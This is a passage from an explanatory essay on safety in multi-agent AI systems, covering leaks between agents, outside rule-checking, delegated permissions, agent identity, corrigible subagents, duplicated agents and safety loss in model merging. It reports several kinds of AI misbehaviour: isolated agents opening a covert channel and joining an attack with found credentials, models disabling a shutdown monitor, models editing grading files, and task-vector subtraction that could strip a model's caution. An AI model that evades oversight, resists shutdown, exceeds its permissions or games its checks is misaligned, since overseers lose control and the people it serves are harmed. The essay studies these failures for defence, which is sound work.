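They then wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario lists its sensitive fields and which of them the task requires. Any other sensitive field that appears in a channel counts as a leak. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a coordinator assigning work to other agents, and collected 4,979 traces (records of complete runs).

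Dividing the work between agents reduced leaks in the final answer from 43.2% of runs, when a single agent did everything, to 27.2%. But messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of runs. Of all the runs with a leak somewhere, about three-fifths had none in the final answer.

Li and colleagues checked what two defences would have caught in these traces. One filters only the final answer. The other checks every transfer to the user, another agent or shared memory, and redacts whatever the disclosure policy forbids. The figures are the share of runs with a leak.

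| Defence | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check at each transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The filter hardly changed the share of runs with a leak somewhere, but a company that inspected only final answers would conclude that it had removed nine-tenths of the problem.

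The test replayed recorded traces, so no agent ran with the checks in place. In a live system, an agent that received a blacked-out field might ask for it again, rephrase the request or fail at its task. The replay also didn't test delegation of authority, so it is no evidence that such checks would have kept the patching agent out of the production settings. AgentLeak's scenarios come with labels that identify the sensitive fields, and a company would have to create its own labels.

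The definition of a leak is also strict. It includes a diagnosis passed needlessly between two agents of one hospital, even if no outsider sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this on the grounds that privacy laws limit internal sharing and that such messages end up in logs. Their defence is fair, but the 68.8% therefore measures unnecessary exposure, not harm to patients.

Redaction can also make the answer useless. When Li and colleagues compared redaction policies on the same traces, the strictest one exposed nothing forbidden but kept none of the permitted information in the final answers. A policy that treated channels and fields differently kept all the permitted information but exposed something forbidden in 1.7% of runs.

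### Rules kept outside the agents

Li and colleagues would stop relying on agents to remember rules and pass them on. Their remedy, Constraint State Governance, works roughly as follows.

1. Someone turns each safety-critical rule into a signed record. It holds a fingerprint of the rule's wording, a test that a program can run, the places where the rule applies, its priority, an expiry time and a version number.
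2. Each agent gets a limited permission. The patching agent may write only in the login folder, the debugging agent may run tests, and the cleanup agent may remove only temporary files.
3. The system labels sensitive material, such as the API key and the company's code.
4. Before any critical action, a program outside the agents works out what the action would read, write, delete or disclose. It then checks that the agent is working from the current rules, that its permission covers the action, that no labelled material is going where it shouldn't, that every rule's test passes, and that the agent has supplied any required evidence.
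5. The program allows or blocks the action and logs the decision. Each log entry changes a running fingerprint of the whole log, so nobody can quietly rewrite an old one.

With this in place, the patch to the login file goes through, supported by the failing test that showed the bug, but the command to delete that test is blocked even if the cleanup agent was never given the rule. The ban still applies after delegation, just as the hook described earlier runs inside subagents regardless of what their instructions leave out.

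Li and colleagues sketch a proof that any critical action taken must have passed all of these checks under the current rules, and that nobody can later alter its record undetected. The proof assumes that attackers can't forge signatures or find two texts with the same fingerprint, which is safe enough with modern cryptography. It also assumes that every critical action goes through the checking program, and that each rule's test is sound. The proof depends mostly on these last two assumptions, and they can fail. A harmless-looking build command can delete tests if the build file tells it to, and a rule that searches messages for the text of a key will miss the same key in another encoding. Li and colleagues advise sending actions with uncertain effects to a sandbox or to a person.

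The paper answers four objections. The first is that many rules, such as "be careful with this data", are too vague to formalise. The paper replies that a rule needs a formal version only if it decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and that people can review the rest. The second is that rules conflict, for instance when an audit requires data that a privacy rule says to delete. The system doesn't resolve such conflicts, but it records which rule prevailed. The third is that constant checking would make agents too slow to use. The paper replies that only critical actions need the full check. The replay logged an average of exactly four decisions per run, which is a light load, though a long coding job would need many more. The fourth is that the system can't guarantee safety from end to end. The paper concedes this and adds that the system doesn't replace sandboxes, monitoring or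 human oversight.

The reply about vague rules requires somebody to decide in advance which actions are critical. That is hard, because the damage in the login job began with an ordinary internal message that few people would have listed as critical.

### Passing on fewer permissions

The limited permissions in this scheme follow an old principle of computer security. A delegate should receive a subset of the delegator's permissions, for no longer than the delegator has them, and the delegator should be able to take them back. If P(x) is the set of things that x may do and T(x) is the time when its permission runs out, every handover from x to y has to satisfy

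P(y) ⊆ P(x) and T(y) ≤ T(x)

A subset of a subset is still a subset, so if every handover satisfies the condition, the last helper in the chain can do nothing that the user didn't permit. An inspector can therefore check each handover separately. Separate checks aren't enough for behaviour, because small tolerated losses add up from copy to copy. Budgets must also meet the further condition on their sum.

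In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) regard telling a helper its limits in ordinary language as inadequate as the only safeguard, because such instructions are too ambiguous and too easy for an attacker to override. They propose that a language model translate the user's wishes into formal access rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. This works best for resources such as the production settings, where making them read-only is simple and reliable. Tests are harder to protect, because the patching agent may have a good reason to edit one, and a file permission can't distinguish correcting a test from weakening it.

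An outside service also has to identify whose agent is calling. South and colleagues propose three linked tokens, which are signed digital statements. The first two identify the user and the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do, when that permission expires, and where a service can check whether it has been revoked. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol people use to let a calendar app read their airline bookings.

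OAuth's token exchange extension lets a program trade one token for another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that an agent's token identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. If the agent uses the user's token instead, the service's records will show that the user deleted the test.

Two names are enough for one handover, but the login job has at least two handovers, from the user to the coordinator and from the coordinator to a helper. *AI Identity* notes that OAuth assumes only one, with the user present to consent. According to *AIP* (2026), an agent holding an OAuth token also can't narrow its permissions for a helper, because only the server that issues tokens can do that. A coordinator trying to save time is therefore likely to pass on all its permissions.

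Macaroons, a kind of token introduced in 2014, solve this part of the problem. The holder adds a condition, such as "only the login folder", computes a new signature from the old one, and hands over the token with only the new signature. The recipient can add further conditions but can't remove any. *AIP* describes macaroons as suitable within one organisation, where everyone who checks the tokens is trusted.

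Even perfect narrowing covers only permissions that exist at the time of the handover. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers approved actions that return something new. If the debugging agent is allowed to start a test server and the hosting company replies with the server's administrator password, the agent gains a power that nobody granted or limited. The paper proposes deciding separately whether to admit that power.

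Credentials can also spread outside the chain. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, which the research group METR investigated. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a channel among themselves, and about 700 later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They had found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other. No delegator had given these agents this authority, so a rule about subsets would not have helped, though a credential that works only for one named agent might have.

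*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for someone, from shutting it down, which ends its operation, and explains that different parties may hold these two powers. A customer could revoke the patching agent's access to the code while the vendor's servers kept the agent running, with the API key still in its context.

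### Standards in late 2026

No common standard yet covers a chain like the one in the login job. Two widely used protocols, MCP for connecting models to tools and A2A for passing tasks between agents, rely on existing authentication methods such as OAuth. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carries a complete chain of delegation that a service can verify, and described a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as early-stage.

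The gap remained in November. Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU* reports a World Bank specialist's ratings of the systems that governments have for dealing with agents. She rated their ability to confirm the identity of the person who approves an action as strong, their ability to establish on whose behalf an agent acts as partial, and their ability to prove that someone may represent a company as weak. She rated the ability to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as "to be built". She wants every grant of authority to record, among other things, who gave it, what it permits, how long it lasts and whether the agent may delegate it further. The record of delegation would matter in the login job, since the user never said whether the coordinator could bring in helpers.

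The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February and received about 650 responses. It is now looking for baseline requirements, including how to establish a delegation, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. China has announced a national standard for connecting agents, with a unified system for managing their identities.

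Meanwhile, companies are improvising their own rules. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from buying on its site, partly because Muse didn't identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in each request. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares this to stating one's name at an unguarded door.

Some of the difficulty is conceptual. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports from the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco that engineers have often failed to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. A service that receives a call from a subagent may need to know which software is calling, which instance is calling, or only that the call is authorised. In *SoulAuth*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also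 separate identity from authorisation, so an agent gets no permissions by proving its identity.

Flanagan also warns that a chain letting a company trace each action to a person could let others do so too. It could reveal, for example, that someone asked for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. A token that proves authority without naming the user would reduce this risk, but it would make it harder to find out who is responsible.

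### Helpers that can be stopped

A helper with narrow, well-documented permissions may still keep working after someone tells it to stop. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They also require any new agents it creates to be corrigible.

Soares and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, and it should not prevent or cause the press. It should create subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all of these conditions.

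The most promising one they examined makes the agent indifferent to the button. Let U_N be its score for the normal goal and U_S a score that rewards shutting down properly. The agent maximises

U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f if somebody does

where f is a correction, worked out separately for each action, that makes the expected score the same in both cases. The agent then won't pay any cost just to make a press more or less likely, and it does shut down when someone presses the button. It can still have a perverse reason to interfere, because it chooses actions by the score it expects if nothing presses the button. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and its expected score rises to 10.

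The agent also has no reason to build helpers that stop. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that ignores stop orders would score 100 on the normal goal, while software that obeys them would take slightly longer to write and score 99. If someone presses the button, U_S gives −1,000 for machinery that keeps going and 0 for machinery that halts. The correction f is then 1,100 for the first and 99 for the second. After a press, the agent scores −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 with machinery that keeps going and 0 + 99 = 99 with machinery that halts. It prefers the machinery that keeps going by one point whether or not anyone presses the button, and a larger penalty wouldn't change this because the correction would grow by the same amount.

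So an agent can obey every stop order and still leave behind helpers that don't. An operator who tests only the coordinator's stop command will miss this. Language model agents don't maximise an explicit formula, so the theorem doesn't predict what they will do, but it does show that a parent agent's obedience doesn't guarantee that its helpers will obey.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a similar example, in which an agent that runs a car factory can build a second assembly line run by a subagent. It can choose a subagent that obeys a stop signal or one that can't, at equal cost. An agent with no special provision for corrigibility has a reason to avoid the unstoppable line, because it considers what will happen after someone presses the stop button. Making an agent indifferent to the button can therefore remove a reason for caution.

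Requiring an agent to keep its helpers stoppable above all else also has a problem. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might use valuable resources checking over and over that it could still shut down. They leave open how much an agent should give up to ensure this.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a different way to score an agent's actions. The reward for an action is what the agent would have expected to achieve if it could refuse all corrections without penalty, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent gains nothing by resisting because it already gets credit as if it had resisted. Hudson also subtracts a penalty for creating any helper agent that isn't corrigible in the same way, large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by creating it.

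The proof for helpers assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. In a coding system, the command that starts a subagent is easy to recognise, but writing a script that will call a language model at midnight also creates an agent, and the script looks like any other file. In Hudson's experiments with single agents, when the prompt told language models to pursue the transformed goal, the rate at which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down fell from 73% to 1%. None of the experiments had agents creating other agents.

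### What Nayebi proves

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi offers a proof that covers agents which start others. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single score with five, in order of importance: waiting for human approval (U₁), keeping the off switch working (U₂), telling the truth (U₃), avoiding irreversible effects (U₄) and doing the task (U₅). The agent maximises a weighted sum,

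α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0

and the gaps between the weights are so large that success at the task can't compensate for, say, a lie. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone and say only true things.

The theorem about helpers extends this to T rounds, in which the agent may also use a "spawn" action to start a new agent. Nayebi defines this action so that every new agent inherits the five values. Inheritance is therefore a premise of the theorem, which doesn't show that a corrigible agent will choose to create corrigible helpers. Whoever builds the system has to ensure that new agents inherit the values.

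The theorem does limit how often the assistant goes wrong when it has learned its values imperfectly. The probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines the errors in what the agent has learned and in how it plans, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. The discount factor γ measures how much the agent values the next round compared with the present one. With no errors, the probability is zero.

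The guarantee weakens quickly when there are errors. The proof needs γ to be small. By Nayebi's calculation, well-chosen weights are enough only if γ is below one-third at best, and beyond that the designer has to cap the rewards. If γ is 0.1 and the job lasts five rounds, the sum in brackets is 11,111, so ε · C has to be below about one in a million to keep the risk under 1%. The true risk could be far lower than the bound, but the theorem guarantees very little for a coding job with hundreds of steps.

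The bound also covers only the assistant's own moves and has no term for the number of helpers. If the assistant starts twenty helpers, and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, even if every helper inherited the assistant's values perfectly.

Having an agent wait for approval before every action works only if the person approving pays attention. Nayebi shows that a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves everything, and guarantees a benefit only by assuming that the overseer stops the agent whenever stopping would be better. South and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without looking, so this assumption is hard to meet in a job with hundreds of commands.

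Inheritance also fails if an attacker rewrites a helper after it has started. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that runs it and misbehaves if and only if the program finishes. A checker that was always right about such agents could be used to determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Nayebi's result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular, simple agent is safe.

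Checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi's procedure runs the agent repeatedly in simulation, adds noise to protect private data, and estimates the fraction of runs that contain a violation. It reports "safe" if the estimate is below a quarter. It would usually pass an agent that exposed a key in one run out of ten, so a company with a zero-tolerance rule would need a much lower threshold and many more runs.

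Controlling how helpers start is easier than examining what they have become. If the host software launches every helper from one approved configuration, with a stop mechanism that the coordinator can't remove, then the launch process itself ensures that helpers can be stopped, much as Nayebi's definition requires. The company still has to block every other way of starting an agent, including the script that runs at midnight.

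## An agent restored in two places

An agent can also start from a saved copy, and people easily forget they have one. Suppose a landlord's agent has collected rent and booked repairs for two years, running on her laptop with one company's model. On Monday she copies it to a rented server and connects the copy to a different model. The laptop keeps a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state from just before the move. On Wednesday the laptop restarts after a power cut, and the old agent starts again from the checkpoint.

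Two agents now remember the same tenants and remember promising a plumber $600 on Friday. Both have the password to the landlord's bank account. If the landlord asks them who they are and what they have promised, they give the same answers. If both keep the promise, the plumber gets $1,200. She needs to know which of them may use the account and carry on the commitments.

### Why comparing them doesn't settle it

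If she chooses the agent that is more like the one she had, she may well choose the wrong one. The laptop agent still runs on the old model, so it probably writes and decides much as before. A closest-continuer test based on behaviour could therefore select this forgotten backup over the agent she deliberately moved. Zhao and Zhao warn that an authorised successor may behave differently, and that an unauthorised copy may answer questions about its identity correctly.

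*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a more general point. Suppose two agents claim to succeed the old one and their stored states match exactly. Both claims carry genuine signatures, but only one signer is entitled to approve a successor. A test that examines only the states gets the same input each time, so it accepts both claims with the same probability. If it never accepts the bad claim, it never accepts the good one either. Examining the agents' memories more thoroughly wouldn't help. To tell the claims apart, the landlord needs something from outside the stored state, such as a record of who approved what.

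He and Yu also compared tests on 576 synthetic changes to an agent's state, of which 240 were legitimate, 240 were illegitimate and 96 had too little evidence to decide. A test of textual similarity accepted 60% of the illegitimate changes and rejected 51 of the legitimate ones. A test of lineage alone, which checks for an authentic record of descent, accepted 80% of the illegitimate changes, because eight of the ten kinds of illegitimate change involved faults that the test doesn't cover. Their full checker, which also examines authority and evidence, made no mistakes. But the cases and their labels came from the same rules that the checker applies, so this result mainly confirms that the program follows its specification.

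Questioning an agent may not even reveal which model it runs on. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave the same 24-item test of behaviour to two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the models gave identical answers. A longer test might distinguish them, but any fixed test can detect only the differences its items cover.

### Moving an agent with one promotion

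Zhao and Zhao hold that a new agent needs more than the old agent's identity record, memory and code to continue as that agent. It must also have a traceable lineage and the authority to continue. The identity record can't provide that authority, because anyone who copies the agent's files copies the record too.

Instead, the authority comes from a procedure with a single promotion point, at which one running agent becomes the only one entitled to act. Under this procedure, the landlord's move would have gone as follows.

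1. *Quiesce and fence.* The laptop agent stops taking new work and finishes or cancels what it is doing. The software raises a counter, called the authority epoch, from 4 to 5, say. From then on, any program that respects the counter refuses requests marked 4.
2. *Checkpoint.* The software saves the versions of the identity record and code, the memory, the unfinished tasks, and the agent's place in each message queue. The bank password can stay out of the file.
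3. *Validate.* Before changing anything on the server, the software checks that the files are intact, that they descend from the right versions, and that the server can do what the tasks require.
4. *Bind.* It connects the new model, the chat service and the server's own credentials.
5. *Rehydrate.* It loads the saved state and opens fresh sessions with the model, but accepts no work while the state is incomplete.
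6. *Verify and resume.* It runs its checks, takes a new epoch, finds out what happened to any action whose outcome is uncertain, and resumes the same tasks.

The server agent becomes the successor only in the last step. If the move fails before then, the landlord can reactivate the laptop agent, but she must first confirm that the server agent isn't active. After the promotion, the laptop agent must stay fenced even if it reconnects.

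For a while, neither agent may act. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) builds the same gap into its Continuity Kernel, a design for controlling which version of an agent's stored state is authoritative. If the system crashes after fencing the old agent but before activating the new one, no agent has authority, which He and Yu prefer to two agents having it. That is sensible for an agent that pays plumbers, since a late payment does less harm than a double one. For an agent that monitors a patient, having no agent in charge might be more dangerous than having two. He and Yu searched 2.8 million reachable states of a simplified model of their protocol and found none that broke its rules, though the search doesn't cover faults in real storage systems.

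When someone asks an agent in a fresh session who it is, it may answer with the name of the model, the host machine or the chat account. To guard against this, Zhao and Zhao's software loads the identity record separately from the code, and their protocol forbids such labels from overwriting the record.

The fence works only on programs that check the epoch. A backup made before the fencing has no mark showing that it was fenced, and the bank does not check epochs. Zhao and Zhao accept that their protocol cannot control a detached copy with working credentials. The promotion determines which agent is entitled to pay the plumber, but to stop the other agent, the landlord has to change the bank password or switch that agent off.

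### What the tests covered

Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent between machines, models and chat services. The agent kept all 22 of its past task numbers, and the machine it had left stayed fenced. In a separate test, an agent on a laptop tidied four records and paused. A desktop then loaded the saved result, checked it and computed the correct totals under the same task number. The laptop copy would not restart.

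They also ran a planned series in which an agent began a small calculation with Codex, continued it with another assistant, Muse, and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five matching runs that stayed in one place. In a further run, they killed the program waiting for Muse's reply. The agent recovered from its saved state, rejected a reply marked with the old request's number, and completed the task once. Including this run and a preliminary one, the series left behind 14 old copies, all of which refused to run.

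These results are good evidence that the fence works on copies that cooperate. They are less informative about the landlord's problem, because no test started a detached copy with working credentials. The tasks were also simple arithmetic, and a person relayed the exchanges with Muse. Zhao and Zhao claim only "mechanical continuity", meaning that the records, tasks and authority carried over.

### Successor, replica and descendant

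The laptop agent isn't the successor, but the landlord still has to decide what it is. Zhao and Zhao's account allows for three results.

| Result | How it arises | Identity record | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successor | An authorised move | The old one | Takes over from the old agent |
| Replica | A second start from the same checkpoint | The old one | Only what an agreed policy allows |
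| Descendant | Someone sets up a separately governed agent from the old one | A new one | Its own |

An accidental restart produces a replica, which has no authority because the landlord has no policy for replicas. She could turn it into a descendant by giving it a new name, a private memory and its own bank account, perhaps so that it can manage another building. Or she could decide that the move was a mistake and go back to the laptop agent.

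Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can make it repeat something it has already done. Suppose the server agent pays the plumber on Friday, and on Saturday she restores Monday's checkpoint. That checkpoint includes the promise but not the payment, so the restored agent may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports tests in which agents repeated an irreversible action after being restored to a point just before it. *L3M* can rewind an agent and restore the files it changed, but it can't undo a web request that the agent has already sent.

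In *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, He and Yu therefore require a restored agent to replay everything recorded since the checkpoint before it regains authority. The Continuity Kernel restores only selected contents from the checkpoint and keeps the current permissions and revocations. If the landlord cancelled the agent's access to her savings on Thursday, restoring Monday's memory doesn't bring that access back. Zhu and Wang treat a restored agent as a new generation with a new number, even if every byte matches the old one, and they still count what the earlier agent spent. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise gives a fork from a checkpoint a new process identity and drops any permissions revoked since then. Such precautions are probably rare, since *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back.

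Zhu and Wang also distinguish retiring an agent from revoking its line. When the server agent takes over, their system retires the laptop agent, which doesn't affect the server agent. But if the landlord learns that someone had tampered with the laptop before the move, she can revoke the laptop agent's authority at its source. Every agent descended from it then loses its authority, including the server agent and any copy that is switched off. To continue, she has to make a new grant that doesn't derive from the old one.

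Under Zhu and Wang's rules, she could also end the old agent and divide its remaining authority between two successors, so that one collects rent and the other pays bills. Any power that only one agent may hold goes to at most one of them. The single promotion point is a policy for cases where the powers can't usefully be divided.

### Keeping past events under one name

Suppose that after a clean move, a tenant disputes a repair that the agent agreed to in March, when it had a different model, machine and password. SoulAuth, the identity system built by Wang and colleagues, gives a long-lived agent a permanent entry called an ActorIdentity. The agent's keys, apps, login sessions and host machine are separate from this entry, so they can change without altering it. The March agreement stays attached to the same actor, and the system never gives a retired actor's identifier to another actor.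 Whether a service should still trust a login from before the move depends instead on the service's rules.

Wang and colleagues contrast this with the approach of Zhao and Zhao, who want a whole agent to persist, including its memory and code. SoulAuth records only that events belong to one actor, and doesn't determine whether the actor still has "the same mind" or behaves the same way. If the new model made the landlord's agent much ruder to tenants, its messages before and after the move would still appear under one name.

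This narrow aim is useful in the tenant's dispute, because the tenant only needs to know whose agreement it was. But it doesn't help the landlord choose between her two agents. If both have the same key, they can log in as the same actor, and the actor's name won't show which of them paid the plumber. The first public version also falls short of the design. It passed 61 checks of whether the software follows the architecture but failed nine others, and some past events still refer to a user account instead of the permanent actor.

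### Authority that learning can't widen

Both agents keep learning after the split, and either might conclude from experience that it is allowed to raise rents. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to let an agent learn freely without gaining authority. The operator writes down the agent's mandate, forbidden acts and maximum authority. The system freezes this description and computes a short digital fingerprint of it, which anyone can recompute when the agent starts. The description does not include the agent's weights, memory or skills, so they can change without affecting the fingerprint.

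A gate outside the agent checks every action the agent proposes and allows only those whose effects stay within the limit. It classifies each action by its effects, so it treats an action that rewrites a test file as a rewrite of that file, even if the agent labels it "update value".

The main theorem concerns a run in which the gate examines n actions:

P(the agent ever exceeds its authority) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

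Here δ_A(n) is the chance that the gate underestimates the effect of at least one action, δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and δ_hash is the chance that someone substitutes another description with the same fingerprint. No term depends on what the agent has learned. The proof assumes the learned parts of the agent can't write to the description, the authority limit, the store of signatures or the gate's code, so learning can change only what the agent proposes. An agent that wrongly concludes it may raise rents will propose more increases, and the gate will block them.

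The first term grows as the agent takes more actions. If the gate has a one-in-a-million chance of misjudging each action, the term could reach about 1% after 10,000 actions and 10% after 100,000. The guarantee is therefore limited by the gate's accuracy, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no program can correctly judge the effects of every possible program. Their approach suits agents with a restricted set of well-defined actions.

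A second theorem covers changes to the limit. Apart from a small chance of forgery or a software fault, only an update signed by the operator can widen it, and that update changes the fingerprint. The agent may narrow its own authority without a signature, but exchanging one permission for another counts as widening.

In experiments, small open models tried to fix code while being told repeatedly that it was still failing. They edited the files used to grade them in roughly three out of ten runs without the gate, but no forbidden edit went through when the gate was in place. This result largely follows from the design, since the same monitor that identifies a forbidden edit also blocks it. Attempts to fool the monitor are more informative: a monitor that checked only names let most of the disguised attacks through, while one that traced which files an action actually opened stopped them all.

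If the landlord had set up her agent this way, neither copy could have gained new powers by learning. But exact copies have the same description and therefore the same fingerprint, so the fingerprint can't show which one is the successor. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues extend the description to include the bodies an agent may occupy, and require a signature for a new body or model supplier. Moving to the new model would then have changed the fingerprint, and a service that could reliably check the fingerprint could have told the server agent from the laptop agent.

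Qin and colleagues compare such an agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. On their account, the commitment that binds the agent makes it the same individual. This gives whoever holds the signing key a great deal of power, and Qin and colleagues leave open who should govern that person. They also warn that people who have to sign too often will stop paying attention, and that the operator may have set the wrong limits.

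### The agent that wasn't chosen

The rule that only one agent may continue is a stipulation, much like the non-branching condition on personal identity. That condition looked odd because it seemed to make a man's survival depend on whether a hospital porter dropped something. But a vote alone can decide who has the authority to sign a club's cheques, even if the losing candidate is equally honest and knows the accounts just as well. The landlord can likewise make the server agent her only representative without saying that it has a better claim to the original agent's past.

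The rule also protects other people. The plumber should get one payment, and a tenant should not receive conflicting answers about a lease. If two agents could each commit the landlord, everyone who dealt with one would have to ask what the other had said. Promoting only one agent removes that burden, provided outsiders can find out which agent holds the authority.

But losing authority doesn't change what the laptop agent is inclined to do. It has the same memories and plans as on Monday, and no record that another agent has taken over. Even if it is conscientious, it may go on writing to tenants and trying to pay the plumber. The landlord has to stop it, or at least cancel its credentials and tell it about the move. The promotion also doesn't guarantee anything about the chosen agent's dispositions. If the new model is less careful with money, the protocol can pass all its checks and still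 give the bank account to the less careful agent.

The promotion doesn't settle every claim. Suppose that on Thursday the laptop agent agreed to reduce a tenant's rent, and the tenant had no way of knowing that it had lost its authority. The promotion record supports the landlord if she refuses to honour the agreement, but it doesn't establish whether the tenant is entitled to rely on the agreement. The laptop agent might conceivably have claims of its own, for instance against deletion, if agents of its kind have interests at all, which the promotion can't settle. Both agents descend from Monday's agent, and if that agent had such a claim, choosing one of them to run the bank account would be a poor reason to think that the other had lost it.

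The landlord may also want to keep something the unchosen agent knows. By Friday the laptop agent has heard from a tenant about a leaking roof, while the server agent has agreed a new lease for the same flat. Zhao and Zhao leave merging such diverging memories as an open problem.

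## Agents and models merged into one

Instead of choosing between her two agents, the landlord could try to merge them. Merging can mean combining the models' weights, the agents' memories, or the agents' permissions, and any of these can happen without the others. The landlord can't combine weights, because that requires two models of the same design and her agents run on different companies' models. She gains nothing by combining permissions, because both agents already have her bank password. But each agent has learned things the other hasn't, so she has a good reason to combine their memories.

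### The arithmetic of merging weights

The simplest method takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

θ_merged = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two models, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the first model's share.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, work with differences instead. When a developer fine-tunes a base model, meaning that they train it further on one task, the *task vector* is whatever changed:

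τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

The developer can then add the vectors for several tasks to the same base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each λ sets the strength of one task. With two tasks, setting both strengths to one half gives the average of the two fine-tuned models. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of vectors for image-recognition tasks, the merged models kept on average 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on toxic comments. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, and someone could use the same method to reduce a model's caution.

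*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that merging models needs no further training and that public websites host tens of thousands of merged models.

Averaging two models' weights can remove a property that both models have. For example, a toy model might have two weights, u and v, and a refusal score of u × v. If model A has the weights (1, 1) and model B has (−1, −1), each scores 1, but their average, (0, 0), scores 0. A mix of three-quarters A and one-quarter B has the weights (0.5, 0.5) and scores only 0.25. The score falls because it depends on the product of the weights, while averaging treats each weight separately. Real networks contain many such products, since each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights.

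Models fine-tuned from one base often avoid this problem because their weights stay close together. If B had the weights (1.2, 0.8), it would score 0.96, and its average with A, (1.1, 0.9), would score 0.99. *AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings of this kind to explain why averaging can even improve accuracy. It also criticizes most merging methods for aiming at accuracy without ensuring safety.

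### Whether safety training survives

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with expertise. They proposed generating examples of safe behaviour and using them to optimise the merge for safety, as for any other skill.

A merged model can also be worse than both of its parents. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined a general Mistral model, which gave harmful responses to 55% of the requests in a standard test, with a mathematical one, which gave them to 46%. When the two were merged with TIES, a common method, the rate was 62%. Their own method, which identifies the weights that matter most to each skill and keeps the two sets of changes apart, reduced it to 16%. However, the resulting model solved only 50% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 61% for a model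 merged by plain task arithmetic and 75% for the mathematical parent.

"Safety" can also cover several properties that don't survive merging equally well. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, 2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse disguised harmful requests and another to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-point scale, then averaged the two.

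| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Grades harm correctly | Answers harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal parent | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| Grading parent | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of the two | 81.1% | 12.7% | 81.0% |

The merged model graded harm worse than chance, but a team that tested only refusal would conclude that the merge had preserved safety. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss of the grading skill to the size of the changes, which were four to five times larger in the refusal parent. That parent was also trained on far more examples. When they retrained it on a matched number, three of the four merging methods still lost the grading skill, and the fourth recovered a little of it but lost most of the refusals. They tested one small model and one pair of skills, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and skills.

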